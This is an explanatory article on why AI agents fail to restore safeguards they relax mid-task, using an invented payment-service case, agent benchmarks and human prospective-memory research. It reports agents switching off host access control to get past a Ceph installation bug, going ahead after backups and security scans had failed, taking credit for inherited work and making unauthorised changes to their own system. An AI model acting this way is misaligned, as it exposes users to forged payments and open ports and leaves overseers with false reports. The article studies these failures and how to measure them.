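# Why AI agents fail to restore constraints they relax during a task

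## What an agent owes after it relaxes a constraint

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands or tool calls and reading the results. Some tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps, and along the way the agent runs into safeguards that block it. For example, a database may reject an import, or a firewall may block a debugging tool. With enough access, the agent can switch the safeguard off and carry on. Switching it back on then becomes part of the task, even though nobody wrote that step down, and agents sometimes finish without doing it. People make the same mistake, and psychologists have long studied it. In 2026, several research groups tested language models for the same weakness.

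### The payment service

The following case is invented, though each part of it is ordinary. A company asks a coding agent to repair a payment service that has stopped recording some customers' payments. The agent can run shell commands, log in to the database and change settings in the company's cloud account. At step 60, the tests that the company asked for pass, and the agent reports success. By then it has made four changes that it has not reversed.

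| Step | What the agent does | Why | What putting it back involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Turns off foreign-key checks in its database session | To import tables in whatever order they come | Turn the checks on, then test the rows imported in the meantime |
| 18 | Switches off webhook signature verification in a configuration file | To replay hand-made payment events, which carry no valid signature | Restore the setting, reload the service, confirm that it refuses an unsigned event |
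| 25 | Comments out the type-check in the build | The half-finished repair fails the check, and the tests cannot start until the build succeeds | Reinstate the line, run the build, fix any errors |
| 31 | Opens a cloud firewall port | To attach a debugger from outside | Close the port, then try to connect to it |

A foreign key is a database rule that a row can only point to another row that exists, so a payment can't belong to a missing customer. The rule gets in the way of bulk imports when the payments table arrives before the customers table. SQLines' *MySQL* recommends switching the checks off for such imports, since working out the correct order can take a lot of effort. A user's request in MySQL's *Bug #92032 Restrict usage of session foreign_key_checks* adds that people switch the checks off because MySQL can't postpone them to the end of a transaction, and that doing so can leave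 the data permanently in violation of the rule.

A webhook is a message that an outside service sends to a company's server when something happens, such as a successful payment. *Set up and deploy a webhook*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, tells developers to make the receiving address public so that Stripe can send it unauthenticated requests. In place of a login, Stripe's sample code checks a signature to confirm that Stripe sent the event. After step 18, anyone who finds the address can post a false report of a payment, and the service will accept it as real.

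The type-check stops the build when one part of a program passes another the wrong kind of data, such as text where the code requires an amount of money. The open firewall port lets strangers try to use the debugger too.

None of this shows in the test results. The tests check whether the service records payments, and it does. They also ran with the safeguards disabled, so they don't show whether the repair will still work once the safeguards are restored.

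### How the run comes to an end

The model in such a system produces only text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, runs the commands, manages what the model sees and ends the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, and the model replies with either a tool call or a message for the user. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle stops when the model sends a message without calling a tool.

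So the payment run ends because the model wrote a report. The basic loop doesn't check the database or the firewall first. If the agent finishes by promising to close the debugging port but calls no tool, the run ends with the port still open. Developers can set a firmer stopping condition, such as a test suite that the agent must pass. Without such a check, according to Anthropic's glossary for its coding agent Claude Code, the agent alone decides that it has finished. The company in the example supplied tests, but they cover the repair and none of the four safeguards.

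Each command's output lengthens the prompt, and Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could exhaust the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary. Codex compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length. In Claude Code, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The agent's reminder to itself at step 18 to turn signature verification back on is no better protected, whereas compaction does not affect the configuration file, which is on disk.

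Harnesses have an undo function, but it reverses only some of an agent's changes. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it and can return the files to an earlier state, which would undo the edits at steps 18 and 25. According to Anthropic, the snapshots cannot capture actions on databases and other remote systems, so they would not help with the imported rows or the firewall. Claude Code also sets restore points at the user's prompts rather than at each step, so rewinding the payment run would undo the repair along with the shortcuts.

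### Constraint, relaxation, obligation

A constraint is a check, permission limit, rule or setting that was in force when the task began. A relaxation suspends or weakens a constraint, and the agent intends it to be temporary. Each relaxation creates a restoration obligation, the duty to put the constraint back before the task ends.

Restoring a constraint means returning it to the state it was in before the agent changed it. If the debugging port was already open when the agent arrived, the agent has nothing to restore, though it may do well to report the open port. If the port was open to one office address and the agent opened it to the whole internet, restoring the constraint means limiting access to that address again. Closing the port altogether would lock out the people who were using it. The agent therefore needs to know the earlier setting, and the easiest time to record it is just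 before changing it.

All four relaxations in the payment case may have been legitimate, depending on what the company allowed and where the agent was working. Replaying unsigned events is routine on an isolated copy of the service, but it would be hard to defend on the live service even for a minute, because the exposure begins at step 18, not step 60. If the company had permitted all four, a reviewer would find no forbidden action in the sixty steps. The fault is that the agent never restored the four constraints, and a monitor that only checks whether each command is permitted would not detect that omission.

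*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "obligations" for safety-critical actions that a task requires and the agent has not performed. In one example, an agent uses a secret key properly and then fails to remove it. In another, written as a training scenario, an agent must switch on a debugging inspector in a company's billing software during a maintenance period, when less trusted jobs are suspended. If the agent leaves the inspector running afterwards, a later job could read private records. The category also includes safeguards that never existed, as when an agent adds a "remember me" login and omits the code that rejects expired sessions. Restoration obligations are narrower and ought to be easier to track, since the agent created each one with a particular command at a particular step.

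### Five stages, and how each can fail

Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intention later without being asked, whereas retrospective memory is recalling past information when asked for it. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, apply prospective memory to agents, defining it as the ability to act on an intention at a specific future cue or state while other activities are going on. *The benefits of mind wandering on a naturalistic prospective memory task* divides such an intention into the action and the time or situation that calls for it. For the firewall, the action is closing the port, and the time is when the debugging is done.

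*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Matthias Kliegel and colleagues' division of prospective remembering into four processes: forming an intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. An agent that relaxes a constraint must recognise that it has to restore it, retain that intention, recall it at the right moment and carry it out, then complete a fifth process by verifying that the constraint has been restored.

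Recognition fails if the agent comments out the type-check at step 25, notes that the build now succeeds, and never registers that it succeeds because it checks less. The agent then forms no intention to restore the check. Tasks seldom point out when a constraint has been relaxed. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this difficulty. In its coding scenarios, a temporary debugging shortcut or a disabled authorisation check comes up in passing, with no request for a reminder, and the model has to raise it unprompted when a later turn makes it dangerous.

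Suppose instead that the agent did recognize its obligation, and wrote at step 18 that it must turn signature verification back on before the task ends. Around step 40, the context window fills and the harness compacts the conversation into a summary. The summary lists the edited files and the tests still failing, but omits the note. The agent that continues from step 41 no longer has a record of the obligation, although it could still discover that verification is off by reading the configuration file.

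An agent can also fail to act on an obligation that is still in its context window. At step 60, the context still contains the command that opened the port and a remark that the opening was temporary. The tests pass, which prompts the agent to write a report without closing the port. To distinguish this kind of lapse from a loss of information, Zhang and colleagues asked the model a direct question about the same conversation. If the model answers correctly, it had kept the fact but failed to act on it. One could similarly ask the payment agent, before it rereads any files, which safeguards it had switched off. An agent that names the port has retained the event, but it may never have recognized a duty to close the port, and the question cannot distinguish this from recognizing the duty and failing to act on it. The wording of the question can also hint at the answer. Zhang and colleagues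 left their coding scenarios out of this comparison because a natural question about them tended to be either too vague or too leading.

The payment agent needs to recall the constraint after the last step that depends on the relaxation and before it sends its final message, because that message ends the run. Closing the port at step 33 would be too early, since it would cut off a debugger that the agent still needs. Bei and colleagues give the example of a user who wants slides shared once they have been approved. A discussion of revisions reminds the agent of the request, but the agent should share the slides only after the approval.

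An agent can remember to restore a constraint and still fail to do it. At step 58, the agent runs the command to delete the firewall rule, but the command fails because the agent lacks permission, and the agent moves on to its report. It might instead use the report to tell the user to close the port. That is much better than saying nothing, but the port stays open until the user acts.

Verification is a separate stage because a command can succeed without restoring the constraint. Foreign-key checks are the clearest case. According to the MySQL manual, whose wording was settled in *Bug #25056 FOREIGN_KEY_CHECKS*, setting the option back to 1 does not trigger a scan of existing data, so the database never verifies rows added while the checks were off. The agent may turn the checks back on at step 59 and still leave behind payments that belong to no customer. Even if the agent never turns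 them back on, someone who inspects the setting the next morning will find the checks on, because the change applied only to the agent's session and lapsed when the connection closed. The data may still be broken.

The memory system that Bei and colleagues built shows how software can fail to separate the last two stages. It removes a one-off intention from its list once the agent has issued the corresponding action, but they caution that issuing an action does not verify that the user's objective is complete. An obligation to restore a constraint should stay open until the agent has seen the constraint working, for example by seeing an unsigned event refused, a connection to the port fail, or a full build run with the type-check included. The agent then needs to rerun the requested tests, because they previously passed with the constraint relaxed.

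### Removed checks and leftover clutter

Two other outcomes can look much like a forgotten restoration. In one, the agent comments out the type-check at step 25 because its repair contains errors it cannot fix, and it intends to leave the check out. The build file at step 60 is identical to the one an agent would leave if it had forgotten. But this agent did wrong at step 25, and a reminder at step 59 would not help because it has forgotten nothing. What the agent wrote when it made the change is some evidence of which case it was. Whether the check fails when someone reinstates it is also evidence, but limited, because a type-check left off by oversight for thirty-five steps may also have let real errors in.

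The other kind of leftover is clutter, such as scratch scripts, old log files or a function that nothing calls any more. A practical test is whether the leftover permits something that a constraint used to stop, as an open port does and an unused function usually does not. Benchmarks do not always make this distinction. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on repairs to computing infrastructure and finds that they mostly restore function but mostly fail the cleanup checks. Its cleanup category includes both packaging residue, which is clutter, and job scheduler limits that had drifted from their proper values, which are constraints.

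The difference affects what to tell an agent. A general instruction to tidy up doesn't specify any of the four obligations in the payment case, and it can cause other mistakes. In *RepoClean* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can remove obsolete code, agents with explicit cleanup instructions sometimes kept code they should have deleted and sometimes deleted code the program still needed. One agent removed a required interface, then wrote and passed a test that checked that the interface was gone.

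## How often agents finish with restorations undone

Several benchmarks have counted failures similar to the one in the payment case, but none of the counts below measures how often that exact failure occurs. *InfraBench* has the most similar setting. Its agents repair faulty servers and clusters, and a hidden verifier then checks the state they leave the systems in.

### Working repairs, unfinished cleanup

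The benchmark has 12 tasks, ranging from restoring power to a machine to setting up a storage cluster. Eighteen configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, attempted every task three times. The agent has full control of the machines, usually for 30 minutes, and nobody intervenes. When it stops or runs out of time, the verifier runs its checks.

The designers sorted these checks into three groups. Functional checks test whether the immediate repair works. Durability checks test whether it survives a restart or an automatic reapplication of the configuration. Cleanup checks test for stale files and settings.

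| Type of check | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup, both tasks | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |
| Cleanup, Slurm task only | 188 of 432 | 43.5% |
| Cleanup, Pelican task only | 1 of 54 | 1.9% |

The pattern held in an August 2026 version that added newer models such as Claude Opus 5. With 15 configurations, the figures for the three groups were 89.0%, 75.0% and 35.2%.

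All the cleanup checks come from two of the 12 tasks, so the 38.9% is not a general rate at which agents clean up. Several of the checks also repeat one requirement on different machines. The 486 results cover only four distinct requirements, one in the Pelican task and three in the Slurm task.

Pelican is software that lets research institutions share data. The task reproduces an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt data server came back with a new cryptographic key while the central registry still held the old one, which blocked all client traffic. The agent has to reconcile the keys, restore the services that depend on them, and clear a marker that tells operators an incident is open. The strongest configurations usually passed 14 of the 15 checks, restoring the flow of data but leaving the marker in place. Only one attempt, with the model Grok 4.5, passed all 15.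 A stale marker can mislead an operator, but leaving it is a failure to clean up rather than a failure to restore a relaxed constraint.

The other task concerns Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on a cluster, and its cleanup checks are more informative. Each run has eight checks: three for leftover package files, three for a job limit that has drifted down to 2, and two for a maintenance setting that starves Slurm's worker process of resources. In the August version, no agent removed the package files, so all the passes came from the other five checks. If that is still true of the current version, agents passed 188 of 270 checks on the job limit and the maintenance setting, or about 70%.

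So agents did much better on the two requirements that resemble a relaxed constraint than the headline figure suggests. This is probably because a job limit of 2 and a starved worker process both get in the way of running jobs, so an agent trying to make jobs run will come across them. A disabled signature check instead makes the service accept more, so I would not expect the 70% to carry over to safeguards like those in the payment case.

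It is also unclear whether agents were instructed to clean up. *InfraBench* describes the residue in one passage as something agents were asked to remove, but in another it describes the missed steps as implicit obligations. The paper does not print the instructions, and the task packages on the *InfraBench* page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, include neither the Pelican task nor the Slurm one. If the instructions did mention the marker, agents failed to carry out an explicit request in 53 attempts. If they did not, agents had to infer that closing an incident includes clearing its marker, and they may not have recognised that obligation.

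### What an instruction to clean up changes

*RepoClean* varied the instruction directly. It took 34 open-source Python projects and put code that their developers had deleted back into the current versions, so that tests failed. In each of the 200 resulting tasks, an agent has to find and remove the obsolete code without damaging anything the project still needs.

Even with detailed cleanup instructions, GPT-6 Astra, the best of seven models, passed all the hidden tests on only 23% of tasks. On average, it deleted 76.2% of the obsolete lines.

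Agents sometimes left obsolete code in place and sometimes deleted too much or made other damaging edits. In Jedi, a code-analysis library, an agent using a DeepSeek model kept an obsolete method for saving an object's state and then wrote a second method to support it. On the 113 tasks where some tests passed at the outset, agents broke at least one working test file in 115 of 791 runs, and all seven models did so at least once. In 72 of those 115 runs the agent also repaired something, so progress on the repair is weak evidence that the rest of the program still works.

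The designers then tested three models on a subset of 40 tasks, replacing the cleanup instruction with a general request to get the repository working again. The share of obsolete lines that agents deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, including a drop from 69.5% to 37.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Functional recovery scores changed by only about six points at most, and one model's score rose.

Missing information probably explains part of that drop. The cleanup instruction told agents that someone had reintroduced remnants of an older version, and it described what such remnants look like. The general request did neither. In another variation, the designers kept the cleanup instruction and added the names of the affected files, which showed agents where to look but not exactly what to remove. With the file names, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 11 of the 40 tasks instead of 6, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved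 7 instead of 8.

*RepoClean*'s agents had to infer from the code which parts were obsolete. An agent undoing its own changes can look them up, as long as its earlier commands are still in its context window. For someone writing instructions, the more useful lesson from *RepoClean* is that asking an agent for a repair does not reliably get it to clean up as well.

### Missing safeguards in finished code

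Obsolete code and stale markers are mostly a nuisance. For security failures, the most relevant count comes from Feng and colleagues, who examined runs on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests agents' code for both function and safety. They classified each safety failure by whether the agent did something it shouldn't have, failed to do something it should have, or both.

| Model | Failed the safety tests | Forbidden action | Unfulfilled obligation |
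|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.77% | 30.00% | 56.92% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.82% | 33.52% | 45.60% |

The table's percentages cover only runs that passed the functional tests, because SusVibes can evaluate safety only for those, so the table gives no rate across all attempts. The sample is a good match for the payment case, where the requested tests also pass.

A model, GPT-5.6-Sol, read each run that had failed the safety tests and assigned it one or both labels. For GLM-5.3, the two labels add up to 86.92% of runs, but only 80.77% of runs were unsafe, so at least 6% received both. The boundary between the labels is also debatable. For example, the "remember me" login mentioned earlier accepts expired sessions, which could be described as unsafe code that the agent wrote or as a check that it omitted. A labeller who leans towards the second description will find more obligations.

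The bigger problem is that Feng and colleagues' table doesn't separate missing features, such as the login's expiry check, from safeguards that an agent disabled and failed to restore. I suspect most are missing features, since SusVibes tests for vulnerabilities in code that agents have just written. But the 56.92% isn't an upper limit on forgotten restorations either, because the labeller reviewed only runs that failed the safety tests. A run in which the agent left a debugging port open but otherwise wrote secure code might not be counted in either column.

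### Protections that agents removed themselves

*InfraBench* provides some of the evidence that agents disable safeguards on their own initiative. For the August version, the team had a model review 9,351 commands from 266 runs. The model flagged 76 as dangerous, 16 of them because they bypassed a safety mechanism. Fifteen of those 16 came from a single task, in which the agent sets up a Ceph storage cluster.

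The installation tool for Ceph has a bug that makes it mishandle information about the host machine. To get past this, agents turned off mandatory access control, which restricts what each program may access, on every machine in the cluster. One agent using Claude Opus 4.8 also mounted an empty file over the interface through which the operating system lists its protection profiles. The August version attributes the bypass to five configurations. The current version counts two that disabled host protection broadly and says other attempts used narrower workarounds.

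This is very close to the payment case. The team does not report whether any of the agents switched the protection back on. The cleanup checks could not have shown this, since they all belong to the Pelican and Slurm tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 has a perfect average score on the Ceph task, so it lost no points for the state in which it left the protection.

Agents also skip protections that fail. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke steps such as backups and security scans, and agents went ahead without that protection in 41 of 249 runs.

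### What the next agent inherits

A forgotten restoration might matter less if the next agent to work on the system noticed it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents take over work that looks finished but isn't. They had agents attempt tasks from two benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and collected 198 end states, from 111 tasks, that the agents had submitted as complete but that still failed hidden tests. A second agent then received the original request and the inherited state, with no information about the earlier attempt.

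All five agents tested did worse when they inherited an environment than when they began the same tasks from scratch. On DeepSWE, where the agent inherits a code repository, success rates fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. Gemini-3.8-Flash dropped from 72.2% to 20.0%. On Terminal-Bench, where the agent inherits a whole machine, including its configuration and running programs, success rates fell by 20.6 to 34.9 points, though on only 21 tasks.

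Li and colleagues call the pattern behind these failures acceptance bias, meaning that the agent judges what remains to be done from the inherited work instead of going back to the request. On DeepSWE, 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, depending on the agent, ended with the same tests failing as at the start. The agents passed most of those tests when they started from scratch. All of them inspected the inherited changes, and they often opened files that the first agent had wrongly left unchanged, but they edited such files in only 6.7% to 15.0% of runs.

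In one case, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited a repository with 11 failing hidden tests. It read the changes and ran the visible tests, which passed, then submitted after 43 steps without editing a file. In its closing message, it described the inherited work as its own. The same model had passed all 11 hidden tests when it started from scratch.

Li and colleagues studied unfinished work, so whether agents accept a relaxed constraint as readily is an open question. I suspect they would accept it more readily, because the second agent in *SWE-Residual* at least had the original request, which described what was missing. Suppose the company in the payment case now asks another agent to add refunds. The agent opens the configuration file and finds signature verification switched off. Its request doesn't mention signatures and the file doesn't mark the setting as temporary, so the agent may well assume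 the company chose it. If the agent records the current settings before it starts, it records the wrong value. It can then restore everything it touches and still leave the service accepting forged payments.

Unauthorised changes can also survive a deliberate cleanup. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) documents an incident in which a deployed agent made unauthorised changes to the system it ran on. Eighteen hours in, a second agent with an oversight role had finished a first cleanup. It had removed a Google Workspace command-line package, and the configuration now contained a zero-tolerance policy on system modifications, which the first agent had acknowledged. But the cleanup had missed two problems. 107 folders of added skills, which are reusable instructions for an agent, were still on the disk, and the file that indexed the agent's skills was corrupted and no longer listed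 the 17 original ones. The folders were gone and the index was back to its original contents only after a full forensic review, at three days.

The incident shows that an agent's acknowledgement of a rule is weak evidence of the system's actual state, although it involved unauthorised additions rather than a legitimate relaxation that the agent forgot to reverse. The reviewers could confirm that the index had been repaired because they knew which 17 skills belonged there.

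### What a direct measurement would need

None of these figures gives the share of agents' own temporary relaxations that were still in place when the agents finished. The *InfraBench* cleanup checks and *RepoClean* mainly test whether agents remove things that were there before they started. The SusVibes count may include some unrestored relaxations, but nobody has counted them separately. The agents did make the Ceph bypasses themselves, but what happened afterwards is unknown.

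To measure directly how often agents fail to restore constraints, researchers would start by logging each relaxation as it happens. Comparing snapshots of the system from before and after the run is not enough alone. An agent that opens a port and closes it again leaves no difference between the snapshots, and the failure rate can't be calculated without counting those successes. The comparison would also include every change the task required. The log should include the agent's stated reason for each relaxation, which helps distinguish safeguards it meant to restore from those it meant to remove permanently.

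The evaluator also needs each constraint's original value from before the agent starts. When it compares the end state with that value, it has to test whether the constraint works. For the foreign-key checks, that means looking for payments that belong to no customer.

Using these, the payment run would score zero restorations out of four. Relaxations that the agent left in place but reported to the user should be counted separately. So should runs that hit a time limit before the agent finished, since they are weak evidence of forgetting. The tasks should also permit the relaxation, or the results won't distinguish forgetting from disobedience.

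The Ceph task already has most of what such a test requires. The obstacle reliably leads some agents to switch off a protection, the machines start each attempt in a known state, and the harness freezes them at the end. If the designers made clear that agents may suspend access control during installation, logged each time one did, and then checked every machine to see whether it was back on, they would have a first estimate of how often agents restore a safeguard.

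## Why people forget to put things back

Counting missed restorations would show how often agents fail, but not why. Psychologists have studied the human version of this failure for more than three decades, mostly by giving people a small task, choosing when it is due and counting how often they miss it. The tasks people forget most often are a lot like closing the open port in the payment case.

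### A busy person and a delayed duty

Most of the experiments follow a method that Einstein and McDaniel (1990) introduced in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, in which participants must remember to do something while busy with something else. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (McGuire and Gutzwiller, 2025) describes the usual steps. Participants first practise an ongoing task, such as memorising lists of words. The experimenter then adds an instruction, such as pressing a key whenever a certain word appears, and gives them an unrelated task for a while so that they don't just wait for the word. Finally, the experimenter reminds them of the ongoing task and they begin it, with the word somewhere in the material.

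*A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) describes one of the 1990 experiments. Twenty-four people aged 17 to 24 and 24 aged 60 to 78 read 42 short lists of words and tried to repeat each list aloud. They also had to press the R key if they saw a target word, which appeared only three times. Some had a familiar target, "rake", and others had an obscure one, "sone".

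| Age group | Target word | Listed words recalled | Key pressed at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Familiar | 86% | 28% |
| Young | Unfamiliar | 82% | 83% |
| Older | Familiar | 76% | 36% |
| Older | Unfamiliar | 80% | 94% |

The older group recalled fewer words, even though its lists were shorter, but was no worse at pressing the key. This suggests that recalling information on request and acting on it unprompted depend on partly different processes. Each figure in the last column comes from about a dozen people with three chances each, so small differences mean little. The effect of the target word is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

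Trafton and Harrison argue that a cue is a weaker reminder when it brings many other things to mind. In their computer simulation, a cue boosts each linked memory by S − ln(fan), where S is the maximum strength of a link and fan is the number of memories linked to the cue. "Rake" has many associations, so each gets a weaker boost, while "sone" has almost none except the instruction to press the key. By the same reasoning, seeing tests pass would be a poor reminder for a human programmer to close a firewall port, because programmers see it every day and associate it with many other things, such as committing the code or telling a colleague.

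An intention to press a key when a certain word appears is event-based, because an outside event signals when to act. A time-based intention is one to act at a certain time or after a certain interval. In *Aging and Prospective Memory*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues studied both kinds, asking people to act every ten minutes in one experiment and whenever a particular word appeared in another. They expected the ten-minute task to depend more on people reminding themselves, since nothing on the screen would prompt them.

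McGuire and Gutzwiller studied another kind of intention, the activity-based intention, which a person must carry out between one activity and the next. Most obligations to restore a constraint are of this kind, and usually no outside signal marks when they are due. In the experiment, 101 people, most of them active-duty military officers, drove a robot through a series of rooms and sorted identity badges in each one. Their event-based task was to press Q if a badge belonged to a medical doctor, and their activity-based task was to say the room number after finishing the badges and before driving on.

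McGuire and Gutzwiller expected the room number to take more attention, because people had to keep track of their own progress. The results only partly fit that idea. A second task that divided people's attention had no effect on either duty, and stress improved accuracy on the room number but did not affect the badges. The sample was also well short of the 152 people the researchers had calculated they needed.

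The experimenter tells participants what to remember in all these experiments, so the results reveal little about people who never recognise an obligation. In *Remembrance of Things Future*, Dismukes (2010) argues more generally that laboratory methods miss some critical features of how people perform outside the lab.

### Whether an intention needs constant attention

Psychologists disagree about how an intention comes back to someone who is thinking about something else. In *Strategic and Automatic Processes in Prospective Memory Retrieval*, McDaniel and Einstein describe two possible routes. A person can keep watching for the event that calls for the action, or rely on the event to bring the action to mind more or less automatically, as when seeing a grocery shop reminds someone to buy bread. Their multiprocess view is that people use both routes, depending on the circumstances. *Dual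 pathways to prospective remembering* describes the automatic route as requiring neither watching for the event nor keeping the intention active.

Other psychologists hold that people remember an intention only by watching for its cue. Rebekah Smith, the best-known advocate of this view, argued in 2003 that people retrieve an intention only if they have already been giving it some attention, whether or not they are aware of doing so. Einstein and McDaniel argue in *Prospective memory* that people can respond to a cue reflexively, without that prior attention. Smith's view predicts that carrying an intention always leaves less attention for other work, while Einstein and McDaniel's predicts that a good enough cue makes watching unnecessary.

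In some settings, having to remember to do something later does make people worse at their current task. In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019), students managed a simulated sector of airspace. They accepted aircraft entering the sector, pressed H to hand over those leaving it, and changed the altitude of any that were on course to come too close to each other. Once in each five-minute trial, a message told them to hand over one particular aircraft with an arrow key instead of H. While they were waiting to do so, the 70 students in the analysis detected 82% of conflicts, compared with 88% at other times. They were also about 60 milliseconds slower at routine handovers, perhaps because they were checking whether each aircraft was the special one.

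Both views can explain that result, since the multiprocess view allows for watching too. To tell the views apart, experiments look for retrieval without watching. One of the experiments in *Multiple processes in prospective memory retrieval* (2005) tested directly for such spontaneous retrieval, and the results supported the idea that it exists and can sustain good performance. *Cue-focused and reflexive-associative processes in prospective memory* compares cues that people already associated with the intended action and cues that they did not. Dividing people's attention made them miss more of the actions when the cues were unassociated. Associated cues tended to bring back the precise action, as one would expect of a reflex.

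Even so, automatic retrieval uses some attention. McGuire and Gutzwiller describe experiments in which Harrison and colleagues encouraged people to rely on it and then gave them a second task. A moderately demanding task did not disrupt retrieval, but generating random numbers did. The evidence, much of it from McDaniel and Einstein's own experiments, favours the multiprocess view, but it also means that a good cue can fail if it appears while someone is fully occupied.

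### Interruptions and the memory-for-goals model

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, offer a more detailed explanation of why an intention fades. They treat a goal as an ordinary memory with a level of activation, and assume that the most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. Activation is

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and T is the time since the person formed it. Rehearsing a goal raises n quickly. When the person turns to other work, n almost stops growing while T continues to increase, so the activation falls. To keep a goal equally active over four times as long, the person has to retrieve it twice as many times in total.

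Goals that a person has finished with also fade gradually, so they compete with the current one. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the strongest competitor the interference level. When someone sets a goal aside, newer goals soon become more active, and it needs a cue to raise its activation above theirs again. A cue can do this only if the person linked it to the goal beforehand by having both in mind at once. For example, detaching a debugger will remind a programmer to close the port only if they linked the two when opening it or learned the link from doing the job before.

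Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs and repeatedly have to set one goal aside to pursue another. New goals arose about every seven seconds. At that pace, the model's best strategy was to spend one or two seconds strengthening each goal, because less time would let it fade too soon and more would make it interfere with later goals. People spent about 2.4 seconds per goal, including some time working out the next one, so the fit is reasonable but loose. The same paper also applies the model to everyday interruptions, but without a new experiment.

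Hodgetts and Jones (2006) later ran such experiments, interrupting people partway through a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. The longer people had set their goal aside, the longer they took to retrieve it, as the equation implies. They also took longer after a more complex interruption, so time alone does not explain the delay. Finstad (2006) cites earlier work in which interruptions of only 15 seconds interfered with prospective memory.

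Besides fading, another cause may be that the last step people did stays active in their minds. Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts*, interrupted people who were judging digits in a fixed sequence, for example by colour, then by whether the digit was odd, then by size. Afterwards, people did worse when the next judgement differed from the last one than when it was the same. In all three experiments, the last judgement before the interruption seemed to stay active, which would make people readier to repeat it than to go on to the next.

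In the air traffic experiment, however, interrupting the students did not make them forget more. In half the trials, Wilson and colleagues took the sector off the screen and made the students manage a different one for 27 seconds before the special handover was due. Error rates were practically the same as in the uninterrupted trials. Errors did rise with the delay between the message and the handover, which was 37, 77 or 117 seconds, whether or not the students were interrupted. An earlier simulation by Stone, Dismukes and Remington had found no such effect for delays between one and five minutes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that its participants held several intentions at once, and that each new instruction may have reminded them of the others.

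The students probably withstood the interruption because the screen gave them cues. When they returned, it showed the same sector, and the special aircraft flashed when it was time to hand it over. An open firewall port gives no similar reminder to close it.

People's own impressions are unreliable here. In a questionnaire afterwards, 70% of the students said the special handover was the task the interruption had made most difficult. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise found that a 15-second phone call lowered new graduates' ratings of their own grasp of a simulated traffic situation, but did not measure whether anyone forgot anything.

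People who can't recall where they were in a task can look for clues. Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, asked 110 people to track moving dots and hid the dots for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the participants did arithmetic. People with a greater working memory capacity, roughly the ability to keep information in mind despite distraction, were more accurate after interruptions of every length. After the 15- and 30-second interruptions, people who were good at visual search also resumed faster, which suggests that they were reconstructing the situation from the screen. Looking can help someone notice a setting they forgot to restore only if the setting is somewhere they will look.

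### The step after the goal

The closest human parallel to an agent's failure to restore a constraint is an error people make even when nothing interrupts them. For example, someone copies a document, takes the copies and leaves the original on the copier glass. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, call this a postcompletion error and give the example of a bank card left in the machine after the cash comes out. In both cases the person knows the missing step, but it comes after they have achieved their main goal.

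Byrne and Bovair studied the error with a computer game in which players destroy enemy ships. The player has to switch on a tracker to fire, then switch it off after destroying the ship. This has the same structure as opening a port to use a debugger. According to the summary by Li, Blandford and colleagues in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (2008), players with a high working memory capacity and no additional task left the tracker on about 15% of the time. The figure was about 75% for players with a low capacity who also had to remember letters during the game.

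Byrne and Bovair argue that the main goal of a task keeps its last step in mind. While a driver is filling the tank, the goal of getting fuel also activates the thought of replacing the cap. When the tank is full, the goal fades and stops activating that thought, just as the driver needs it. A step in the middle of the task doesn't have this problem, because the goal is still unmet and continues to prompt the remaining steps.

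Altmann and Trafton accept most of this but disagree about how forgetting works. In Byrne and Bovair's model, the total amount of activation is fixed, so a completed goal fades only if other thoughts take up its share. Altmann and Trafton point out that people with less on their minds should then make more errors, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the tracker game. In their own model, completed goals fade with time regardless. Their model also implies that people forget the last step by default, and usually avoid this because practice has turned the step before it into a cue.

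Li and colleagues tested this by interrupting people as they ran a simulated doughnut machine. Participants set the dough, shape, frosting, sprinkles and fryer, in that order. They then pressed a button to make the doughnuts and dismissed a report that showed how many they had made. They had to clean the machine before turning to a second computer to collect the next order, but the machine gave no sign that it needed cleaning. In some trials, a 75-second arithmetic task interrupted them, either just before the cleaning or earlier.

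| When the interruption came | Forgot to clean the machine | Did another step out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately before the step | 29.8% | 22.6% |
| Earlier in the task | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| No interruption | 8.6% | 0.6% |

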